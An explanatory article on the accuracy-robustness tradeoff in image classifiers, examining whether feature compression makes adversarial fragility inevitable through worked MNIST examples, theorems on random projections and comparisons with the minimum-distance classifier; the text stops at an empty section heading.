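# The accuracy–robustness tradeoff in classifiers: does compressing the input make fragility inevitable?

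## Classifiers, perturbations and the claim in outline

The accuracy–robustness tradeoff is a proposed limit on machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". The proposal is that a classifier must give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to them. Image classifiers with excellent test results can change their answers after alterations too slight for a person to notice, and researchers have argued about the reason since 2013. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) list four competing explanations and defend a fifth, the feature compression hypothesis, which is that classifiers are fragile because they decide on a compressed version of the input. On the strongest reading of that hypothesis, fragility is inherent in classification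 and better training cannot remove it.

### From 784 numbers to one label

MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. If each pixel's brightness is represented by a number between 0 and 1, the image is a list of 784 numbers, or equivalently a point in 784-dimensional space. In general, N is the length of such a list.

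A neural network turns the list into ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score becomes the label. In the usual construction, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the label.

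Gradients measure how a small change in the image affects the scores. The gradient of a score is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. As a vector in the 784-dimensional space, it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of all ten scores into a table with ten rows and 784 columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change to the image gives approximately the change in every score. The approximation gets worse as the change grows, because the network is not linear.

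The loss is a single number that is large when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. Both training and attacks use its gradient. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that, unlike random noise, is chosen to make the classifier err. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, and it is meaningful only with a stated measure of size. Carlini and Wagner describe the three measures in common use. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count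 the same.

These measures can rank the same two perturbations differently. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ0 size of 784. Switching a single pixel from black to white gives one whose size is 1 by all three measures. The single-pixel change is therefore larger by ℓ∞ but smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

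Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within a stated budget. A small teaching experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a compact network on MNIST, with no defence of any kind, and measured a clean accuracy of 98.63%. They then attacked it under ℓ∞ budgets of increasing size:

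| ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a one-step attack | 98.63% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 1.72% |
| Accuracy under a 20-step attack | 98.63% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 0.41% |

In one example, the network correctly classified an image of a 7 with 99.9% confidence. After a one-step attack with a budget of 0.15, it classified the same image as a 1 with 71% confidence.

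The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, whichever raises the loss. The 20-step attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Both rows use the same network and budgets, yet at a budget of 0.15 accuracy is nearly twice as high under the one-step attack. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds, which is much harder to obtain.

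One can measure robustness either by counting errors at a fixed perturbation budget or by finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a given input. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes both practices. Benchmarks mostly report accuracy at a fixed budget, while the theory of feature compression uses smallest distances.

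An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as 1 for an image of a 7. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. A proof that a small targeted perturbation exists therefore also shows that a small untargeted one exists.

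The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation is training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a small value of the whole expression would guarantee that few allowed perturbations succeed. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the solution, so the guarantee depends on how close the attack comes to finding the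 worst perturbations. The best digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to learn robustly than to classify clean images alone.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three different meanings of "making the classifier err" in the literature. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to the original input x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the perturbed input.

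| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier's answer has changed |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the perturbed input |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer is wrong for the original input |

All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and an invisible perturbation, so the choice of definition makes little practical difference. The formula for adversarial training uses the corrupted-instance definition, since y is the label of the original image. Benchmarks use the same definition to measure robust accuracy.

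The definitions can give different results when a perturbation changes the true class. Suppose someone erases the horizontal stroke of a 7 until any reader would call it a 1, and a perfect classifier changes its answer to 1. This is an adversarial example under the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because the new answer is correct. A perfect classifier cannot have adversarial examples under the error-region definition, however large the perturbation budget.

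Diochnos and colleagues show that the same rule can look very robust by one definition and fragile by another. They use rules that answer "yes" to a string of random bits only if every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the true rule has 4 bits on its list and the learned rule has 100, an attacker who wants to change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes" must turn every 0 among those 100 bits into a 1, which by their formula takes about 50 changes on average. But the attacker never needs more than 5 changes to reach a string that the learned rule gets wrong, because it is enough to make the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

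These differences in definition affect which classifiers a theorem covers. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that Mahloujifar and colleagues used the error-region definition to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable on certain kinds of data. That proof covers only classifiers that make some mistakes on clean inputs. A similar theorem by Shafahi and colleagues uses the definition based on changed predictions, and it applies to perfect classifiers too.

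### The discovery

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get an email past a linear spam filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013.

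Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew wide attention to the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a visually almost identical image that the network got wrong. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas accuracy was still about 50% under random noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable. The perturbations also carried over between networks. Some computed for one network and enlarged to size 0.1 caused a 43% error rate in another network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

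A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness and that no one had yet built a model that resisted adversarial perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

### The claim in three links

In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues at the University of Iowa (2019) offered an explanation that would make the weakness unavoidable. They compare a classifier to a radio receiver that has to work out which message a noisy signal carries. Each class has a set of valid signals, such as all the ways of writing a 7, and they assume that valid signals from different classes lie at least 2r₀ apart in ℓ2 distance. A receiver that always chose the class of the nearest valid signal could then withstand any perturbation shorter than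 r₀. They use this rule, the minimum-distance classifier, as the benchmark for what is possible.

They then suppose that a real classifier works in two steps. A compression map h reduces the N input numbers to M numbers, with M much smaller than N, and a decision function g maps those M numbers alone to a label, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). They also assume h never sends valid inputs from different classes to the same point, so compression by itself does not reduce clean accuracy. For MNIST, N is 784 and M can be as small as 10, the number of scores.

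The full argument for an inevitable tradeoff has three links:

1. Prediction requires discarding information. Pen thickness and slant vary from one 7 to the next, and a classifier that generalises has to disregard them.
2. Discarding information creates small damaging perturbations. An attacker only has to move the M compressed numbers, and can do so with a change to the input much smaller than the real distance between classes.
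3. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict.

Xie and colleagues write that efficient classifiers "must remove" a large amount of information. In *Trust but Verify*, a longer version that appeared a few months later, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) wrote "often remove" in the same sentence. Both papers call fragility an "unavoidable consequence" of compression, which Yi and colleagues illustrate with a projection. Two points in a room are never closer together than their shadows on the floor, and the shadows may nearly touch while the points are far apart. A classifier that sees only the shadows can be fooled by moving a point only as far as the distance between the shadows. Gao and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later analysed specific network designs. Their co-author Ziqing Lu described fragility as "a mathematical consequence of the trained neural network performing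 feature compression" in an announcement from the University of Iowa (2026).

A separate literature studies the conflict between accuracy and robustness without starting from compression. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a tradeoff exists in a simple artificial setting and attributed it to robust classifiers learning different features from standard ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) split a classifier's error under attack into natural error, on inputs it gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, on inputs it gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can push to a wrong answer. This split holds for any classifier, but a tradeoff exists only where reducing one kind of error increases the other.

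Each link in the argument can be true or false independently of the others. Xie and colleagues maintain that a classifier that does not compress its input can withstand both random and worst-case noise, so their claim that fragility is inevitable depends on accurate prediction requiring compression. Even if it does, compression must also cause fragility. For example, a rule that uses only the average brightness of an image reduces 784 numbers to one, but the smallest change that reverses its answer depends on how much the classes differ in brightness. Networks might also be fragile for other reasons. The alternative explanations that Gao and colleagues list include the near-linearity of networks, sharply curved decision boundaries, and patterns in the data that are predictive but easily reversed.

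Fragility in one classifier also doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since a different classifier for the same task might be just as accurate and much more robust. The data could also force a conflict on every classifier, whether or not it compresses the input. The choice of definition matters here too. Diochnos and colleagues note that the proof by Tsipras and colleagues uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust, so a conflict can arise only among classifiers that make mistakes.

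## Why a compressed input resists random noise but not an adversary

Xie et al. and Yi et al. compare a classifier to a radio receiver, or decoder, to explain why networks can cope with heavy random noise yet fail under much smaller changes chosen by an attacker. In this comparison, noise means anything that alters the image before it reaches the classifier, including blur and an attacker's changes.

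### The classifier as a decoder

Engineers who design a communication system can space its signals far apart so that noise rarely turns one into another. In a classification task, nobody chooses the signals, and each label has a great many. In voice recognition, for example, the label is the sentence, but the sound wave also depends on the speaker's pitch, accent, loudness and emotion. Yi and colleagues call these nuisance parameters. Varying them while holding the label fixed gives that label's set of valid signals.

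A compressed classifier applies its decision rule g only to the M numbers in the compressed input h(y). To analyse one, Yi and colleagues find each label's valid signal nearest to the image and draw a ball of radius r around it. The classifier assigns a label exactly when the compressed input matches the compressed version of some point in that label's ball. They call the classifier robust to random noise of length l if adding such noise in a uniformly random direction leaves the label unchanged with probability close to 1.

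For example, let N be 784 and M be 10, as for MNIST, and suppose there is one valid 7, c₇, and one valid 1, c₁, at a distance of 20. Then r₀, half the distance between the classes, is 10. The distance of 20 is chosen for convenience. Real digits lie closer together, since even an all-black image and an all-white one are only 28 apart. All the lengths that follow scale in proportion to the distance between c₇ and c₁.

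### Linear compression

In the simplest case, each of the M numbers is a weighted sum of the pixels, so h(y) = Ay, where A is an M × N matrix. Yi and colleagues draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution. They concede that linear compression may not reasonably model practical systems, but use it because the results partly carry over to nonlinear systems.

Suppose an attacker wants the image x to produce the same compressed numbers as some target t. The perturbation w must satisfy A(x + w) = At, or equivalently Aw = A(t − x). Any perturbation is the sum of a part in the row space of A and a part perpendicular to it. The row space consists of all combinations of A's rows and here has ten dimensions. The perpendicular part adds length without changing any of the ten compressed numbers, so the shortest solution lies entirely in the row space. The only solution there is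 P(t − x), the projection of t − x onto the row space.

Because the weights are random, the row space has no preferred direction, so projecting a fixed vector onto it is equivalent to keeping the first ten coordinates of a random vector of the same length. The squares of a random unit vector's 784 coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/784 and the sum of ten averages 10/784. The projection therefore has about √(M/N) times the original length. In the example, √(10/784) is 0.113, so a distance of 20 shrinks to about 2.26.

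An attacker can therefore give a 7 the same ten numbers as a 1 by adding a perturbation of length 2.26. The altered image is still 19.9 away from the 1, so Yi and colleagues also propose detecting attacks by reconstructing an image from the label and comparing it with the input.

The attacker does not even have to go that far, since reaching the edge of the target's ball is enough. Compression brings the centres closer together but does not shrink the balls. A ball of radius r extends a distance r in every direction, including those in the row space, so its projection is still a ball of radius r. With high probability, when M is large enough, a successful targeted perturbation exists with

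‖w‖ ≤ √(1 + τ) · √(M/N) · ‖c₁ − x‖ − r

where τ is any small positive number. If r is 1 and the attacker starts from c₇, the limit is about 1.26.

Random noise of length l also shrinks under the projection, to about l√(M/N). It is nearly perpendicular to any displacement the image already has, so the squared lengths add. The classifier keeps answering "7" with high probability as long as

l < (1 − τ) · √(N/M) · √(r² − (M/N) · ‖x − c₇‖²)

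For an image exactly at c₇, the limit is close to √(N/M) · r, or 8.85r. When r = 1, the classifier withstands random noise of length 8.85 but gives the wrong label after a chosen perturbation of length 1.26. The attacker can put the whole perturbation into the ten dimensions that affect the label, while random noise spreads over all 784.

### Where correct labels and tolerance compete

The radius r cannot be as large as one likes. If the compressed balls overlap, some inputs qualify for both labels. With the compressed centres 2.26 apart, the balls stay separate only if r is below 1.13. For the full image the ceiling is 10. At the ceiling of 1.13, the limit for random noise is 8.85 × 1.13, which is again 10. The same calculation for other values of M gives:

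| Numbers kept (M) | Distance between compressed centres | Ceiling on worst-case tolerance | Tolerance to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 20 | 10 | about 10 |
| 196 | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| 49 | 5 | 2.5 | about 10 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.13 | about 10 |

The last column stays the same because compression shrinks the noise and the gap by the same factor. All the harm comes from the ceiling on the ball's size. A ball of radius 1 is no easier to leave after compression than before, but a classifier that uses all 784 pixels can have a ball ten times as large.

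The example also shows exactly when accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose half the test images are c₇ and half are c₁, and let g be any decision rule at all. The best possible results depend on the perturbation budget:

| ℓ2 budget | Best results using the ten numbers | Best results using the full image |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.13 | Clean 100%, robust 100% | Clean 100%, robust 100% |
| 1.13 to 2.26 | Clean 100%, robust 50% | Clean 100%, robust 100% |
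| 2.26 to 10 | Clean 100%, robust 0%; or clean 50%, robust 50% | Clean 100%, robust 100% |

For attacks smaller than 1.13, a boundary halfway between the compressed centres protects both images. Above 1.13, the boundary can protect one image only by exposing the other. Moving it towards c₁, for example, protects c₇ and exposes c₁, though both clean images still get the right label. Above 2.26, an attacker can make either image match the other exactly. A rule that labels both clean images correctly then has a robust accuracy of zero, while a rule that always answers "7" scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy. This tradeoff holds only among classifiers that use these ten numbers.

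### Ten numbers is not many

The theorem requires M to be "big enough", and 10 is small for this purpose. In the proof, the chance that the projected length exceeds √(1 + τ) times its typical value is at most e^(−Mτ²/12), for τ below 1. With M equal to 10, the bound is still about 43% as τ approaches 1, so the proof guarantees only about a 57% chance that the length is below 3.2.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a sharper estimate for random projections. Its formula puts the compressed distance in the example between about 1.0 and 3.7 with a probability of at least 90%. That is a wide range around the typical figure of 2.26, but even 3.7 is far below 20. Ten digits give 45 pairs of classes, and the pair that ends up closest sets the upper limit on r.

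These probabilities also apply to one image and one target at a time, for a freshly drawn A. A working classifier uses the same compression for every input, and an attacker can search all the valid 1s for the easiest one to imitate. *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies this situation for sketches, which are short lists of weighted sums used to estimate the length of a long vector. No fixed sketch works for all vectors, because some changes to the vector leave the sketch unchanged and some small changes move it a long way.

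Yi and colleagues' attacker knows the matrix A, but Ahmadian and colleagues show that an attacker does not need to. Blind guessing takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with k, the number of sums kept, but an attacker who uses the answers needs only about k² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker repeatedly adds random noise to a simple test vector and records whether each estimated length is above or below a threshold. Adding up the noise vectors, with a plus sign for "above" and a minus sign for "below", gives a harmful direction. The result is about estimating lengths, not predicting labels, and it guarantees failure only for the estimator that is optimal for the attacker's queries. But it confirms that random and chosen errors behave very differently under compression, and it does not assume that the matrix was drawn at random.

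### Differentiable compression

Neural networks are not linear, so Yi and colleagues prove a second theorem, which covers any compression map that is differentiable at x. As ε shrinks to zero, the worst perturbation of length ε moves the compressed numbers at least √(N/M) times as far as a random perturbation of the same length does on average.

The proof uses singular values. A very small perturbation w changes h by approximately Jw, where J is the M × N Jacobian of h at x. The input space contains M perpendicular directions, v₁ to v_M, with sensitivities σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_M, called the singular values of J. Under this approximation, a unit step along vᵢ moves the compressed numbers a distance σᵢ, and the movements for different directions are perpendicular to one another. A step perpendicular to all M directions has no effect to first order.

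1. The worst unit perturbation is a step along v₁, which moves the compressed numbers a distance σ₁.
2. A random unit vector o moves them a distance whose square is σ₁²(v₁·o)² + … + σ_M²(v_M·o)². Each (v_i·o)² averages 1/N, so the average of the whole sum is (σ₁² + … + σ_M²)/N. This is at most Mσ₁²/N, because σ₁ is the largest.
3. An average length is never greater than the square root of the average squared length. The average movement is therefore at most σ₁√(M/N).
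4. Dividing σ₁ by this figure gives a ratio of at least √(N/M).

For 784 pixels compressed to ten numbers, the ratio is at least 8.85, and it is close to 8.85 when the ten sensitivities are equal. If one sensitivity is much larger than the rest, the ratio approaches 35, because the compressed numbers then respond almost entirely to a single direction, and random noise rarely has much of its length in any one direction. Yi and colleagues also give a bound for a Jacobian whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. In that case, σ₁ is close to √N + √M and the average movement is close to √M, which makes the ratio in the example about 9.9, slightly above the 8.9 from their stated bound of √((N + M)/M).

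Unlike the linear theorem, this one does not need a random compression, but it shows only how far the compressed numbers move. Whether they move far enough to change the label depends on g and on the distance between the compressed classes. The theorem also holds only in the limit of very small perturbations.

### Does the approximation hold at realistic distances?

Earlier work gives some reason to trust the linear approximation further out. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that a two-class linear classifier withstands random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √N. This corresponds to M = 1.

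In the 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues extended the analysis to curved boundaries and to an attacker who can use only a random subspace with m dimensions. If the boundary is flat enough, the smallest successful perturbation grows by a factor of about √(N/m). The geometry is the same as in Yi and colleagues' proof, except that the random subspace restricts the attacker instead of the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues measured this growth on four trained networks, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The average growth was never more than 10% above the prediction. For the smallest subspaces, the predicted growth is tenfold, so the boundaries behaved as if nearly flat, on average, out to about ten times the smallest adversarial perturbation.

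Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random noise crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance a from the image, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R, the chance of crossing is at most

½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(N/2)

With a = 1.13, R = 10 and N = 784, the chance is at most 0.33%. Someone testing the classifier with random noise would need hundreds of attempts per image to expect a single error, and that number grows exponentially with N.

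Experiments by Sutton and colleagues show the same contrast, though the rates do not fit the formula. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each. In the median case, the networks labelled 99.4% of test images correctly, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 53% of them. For each successfully attacked image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's size. At up to twice that size, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.09% of the images. The figure was 13% at up to five times the size and 57% at up to ten times.

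Random noise would almost never cross a flat boundary at twice the size of the adversarial perturbation. It would cross at most about 0.01% of the time at five times the size, and about 99% of the time at ten times. The real boundaries must therefore curve towards some images and away from others. The attack may also have missed the smallest perturbation for some images, which would make random noise look more effective than it is at low multiples. Fawzi and colleagues' averages can still be accurate, because they depend much less on the fine details of the boundary than rare crossings do.

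The same geometry limits how well random noise works as a defence. Sutton and colleagues added noise to the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Even large amounts of noise did not make the networks significantly less susceptible to attack, and accuracy on clean images fell sharply.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. The projection argument depends on this norm, because splitting a vector into perpendicular parts gives the shortest solution only when length is Euclidean.

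Yi and colleagues also assume that the classes are a fixed distance apart and that inputs from different classes never compress to the same numbers. The first assumption fails for ambiguous handwriting, because r₀ is zero if some scrawl is both a valid 7 and a valid 1. The second is a strong assumption for a random compression to ten numbers. If 7s vary in five independent ways and 1s in another five, the differences between a 7 and a 1 can fill ten dimensions, which is enough for some 7 and some 1 to compress to the same ten numbers. Compression would then reduce clean accuracy as well as robustness.

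The least realistic assumption is that A is independent of the classes. The factor √(M/N) comes from a row space oriented at random relative to c₁ − c₇. But training adjusts a network so that its outputs separate the classes, and a compression aligned with c₁ − c₇ could keep much more of the original distance of 20. The linear theorem therefore applies to typical random compressions and cannot prove that every accurate classifier is fragile.

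*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) drops the assumption of linearity and studies ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between layers, and the sign of its single output is the label. For most choices of weights and most inputs x, a perturbation of size about ‖x‖/√N, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign.

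The proof starts by scaling the input x to length √N. The output of a random network then has size at most about √(ln N). Because each layer is so much narrower than the last, the neurons that stay active can still move the next layer in any direction, which keeps the gradient from becoming small anywhere near x. Following the gradient therefore changes the output at a steady rate and soon brings it to zero. The fragility comes from the network rather than the data, because the result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust.

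However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no useful accuracy to trade away. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, they found adversarial perturbations a few units long, compared with a length of 28 for the images. Every hidden layer in those networks had 100 neurons, so the networks did not meet the theorem's condition that each layer be much narrower than the one before it.

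Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, looked for support for the feature compression hypothesis by adding redundancy to the input instead of removing it. They derived the attacks that most reduce the mutual information between signal and label, which measures how much the signal reveals about the label. Such attacks become much harder when the classifier receives several copies of the input, and they count this as evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence is indirect, because copies help under almost any explanation of fragility. Four copies of each image increase the distance between c₇ and c₁ from 20 to 40, which makes the task harder for an attacker who has to alter every copy, whether or not the classifier compresses them.

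### The gap exists without compression

Both theorems compare the effects of worst-case and random input perturbations on the same classifier. Gao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 papers, later objected to explanations of this kind. They point out that almost every classifier, including theoretically optimal ones, has a gap between average and worst-case performance, so the gap cannot explain why neural networks in particular are so fragile.

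The example supports them once the classifier chooses the nearer centre, instead of requiring the input to fall inside a ball. With all 784 pixels, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length 10. Random noise has to reach a length of about 120 before it causes errors 1% of the time, because only a small part of it points from one centre towards the other. After compression to ten numbers, these lengths are 1.13 and about 13.6. Under this rule, compression lowers both tolerances by a factor of 8.85, so the ratio of random to worst-case tolerance stays at about 12. The fall in worst-case tolerance from 10 to 1.13 is the loss that needs explaining, and measuring it requires a comparison with the most robust classifier possible for the same task.

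## How trained networks compare with the most robust classifier possible

Gao and colleagues compare networks with the minimum-distance classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the nearest valid example. No accurate classifier can be more robust for a pair of examples from different classes. If the two examples are a distance L apart and both are labeled correctly, the decision boundary must cross the line between them, so at least one example is within L/2 of the boundary. The minimum-distance classifier puts the crossing exactly halfway.

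By this standard, Gao and colleagues conclude, a network's worst-case tolerance can be as little as 1/√N of the best possible. In their first example, the minimum-distance rule withstands random noise of order N and worst-case perturbations of order √N. The network withstands random noise of order √N and worst-case perturbations of constant order. The ratio of random to worst-case tolerance is therefore the same for both. A 2026 conference version is titled *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, while a two-page student abstract by the same researchers has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

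### One training point per class

Theorem 1 concerns N training points in N dimensions, each with its own label. The coordinates are independent standard normal variables, so the points have length about √N and lie about √(2N) apart. When N is 784, the length is about 28 and the distance about 39.6, and the minimum-distance rule tolerates perturbations of nearly 20. The theorem assumes that at each training point the network outputs a score of exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. It concludes that a perturbation whose length does not grow with N changes the label.

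The proof treats the network as linear, so each score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The score for one class must be 0 at the other 783 training points, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves a single direction. The class's own training point has length 28, but its component along that direction is only about 1. The score therefore rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 1, and an attacker can bring it back to 0 by moving the input that far. The perturbation in the proof swaps the scores of two classes. Its root-mean-square length is 2 for any N, and half of it is enough to make the scores equal.

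However, the minimum-distance rule is itself linear here. The squared distance from an input x to a training point xᵢ is

‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + ‖xᵢ‖²

where ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Since ‖x‖² is the same for every class, the nearest training point is the one that maximises ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ − ‖xᵢ‖²/2. This is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant (a bias), which a one-layer network with 784 outputs can compute. So neither linearity nor the number of outputs makes a classifier fragile on this data.

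Unlike the theorem's network, the minimum-distance rule does not produce exactly one-hot outputs. At a training point, its score for the correct class is about 392, while the other 783 scores scatter around −392 with a standard deviation of about 34, so the label is right by a wide margin. The one-hot condition requires zero scatter, which a linear network can achieve only by turning its weight vectors away from the directions that separate the classes. Gao and colleagues justify the condition by noting that an accurate classifier must give the correct class the highest score, but that is a much weaker requirement.

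The condition also reduces robustness substantially only when there are about as many training points as dimensions. With ten classes and one point for each, a weight vector must be perpendicular to only nine points. The component of the class's own point perpendicular to those nine has length √775, or about 27.8, compared with 28 for the whole point, so a network with the smallest suitable weights is almost as robust as the minimum-distance rule.

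Theorem 5 covers any linear network without biases and does not require the one-hot condition. The smallest perturbation that makes one class outscore another is never longer than the input's projection onto the plane spanned by the two classes' weight vectors. This limit is small only if both weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the input. If the weight vectors are the training points, the plane contains the whole input, and the theorem does not imply fragility.

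Although the statement of Theorem 1 also allows a nonlinear hidden layer, the conclusion does not hold for one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, built a two-layer ReLU network in which each hidden neuron responds to a single training point. For perpendicular points of length √N, neuron j computes

max(0, 2⟨xⱼ, x⟩/N − 1)

which is 1 at its own point and 0 at all the others. They combined the neurons to separate two classes. If each neuron instead supplies the score for its own class, the outputs are exactly one-hot, yet no perturbation shorter than √N/2, or 14, changes the label. Random Gaussian points are so close to perpendicular that the same design works for them with a slight adjustment. The fragility in Theorem 1 therefore needs both exact outputs and a linear network. The University of Iowa described deep networks as "fundamentally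 limited" on high-dimensional data, which is more than this theorem can support.

The network in Theorem 1 also preserves all the information in its input. It uses an invertible matrix to turn 784 pixels into 784 scores, so anyone who knows the matrix can recover the image from the scores. This paper uses "compression" to mean the angle between the direction to which a classifier is sensitive and the direction that separates the classes, whereas the 2019 papers used it for a map that reduced N numbers to M.

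### A label hidden in one bit

Theorem 6 has far more training points. Each is a combination of the N columns of a random Gaussian matrix A, with every column either added or subtracted:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N, where each z is +1 or −1

There are 2^N such points, and the label is the last sign, z_N. Gao and colleagues prove that points with different labels are at least a constant times √N apart. For large N, the nearest point with the other label is almost certainly the one that differs only in its last sign, at a distance of about 2√N. The minimum-distance rule then tolerates perturbations of size up to about √N, which is 28 when N is 784.

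The theorem assumes a linear network that scores the correct class exactly +1 and the other class exactly −1 at all 2^N points. The scores must stay the same when any of the first N − 1 signs changes, so the weight vectors must be perpendicular to the first N − 1 columns. Again, only one direction is left, and the remaining column extends only about 1 along it, so a perturbation of about that length reaches the boundary.

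Here the conclusion nearly holds even if the outputs need only the right sign. A linear boundary that gets every point right must separate all the weighted averages of one class from those of the other. In these averages, the first N − 1 coefficients can be chosen between −1 and 1 to almost cancel the last column. Without those limits, the remainder would have a length of about 1, as in the exact case. With them, a random-matrix estimate gives about √(½ ln N) for large N, which is 1.8 when N is 784. Some points must lie at least that close to the boundary, and the average tolerance over all points grows at the same slow rate, so relaxing the condition recovers little of the possible 28.

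The two theorems describe classifiers that fail to be robust for different reasons. A linear rule can be optimal when each class has one point, but no accurate linear rule is robust when a single hidden sign sets the label. Theorem 6 does not rule out robust nonlinear classifiers such as the minimum-distance rule, but that rule may be impractical to compute because it has to find the nearest of 2^N points.

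### Alignment and the size of an attack

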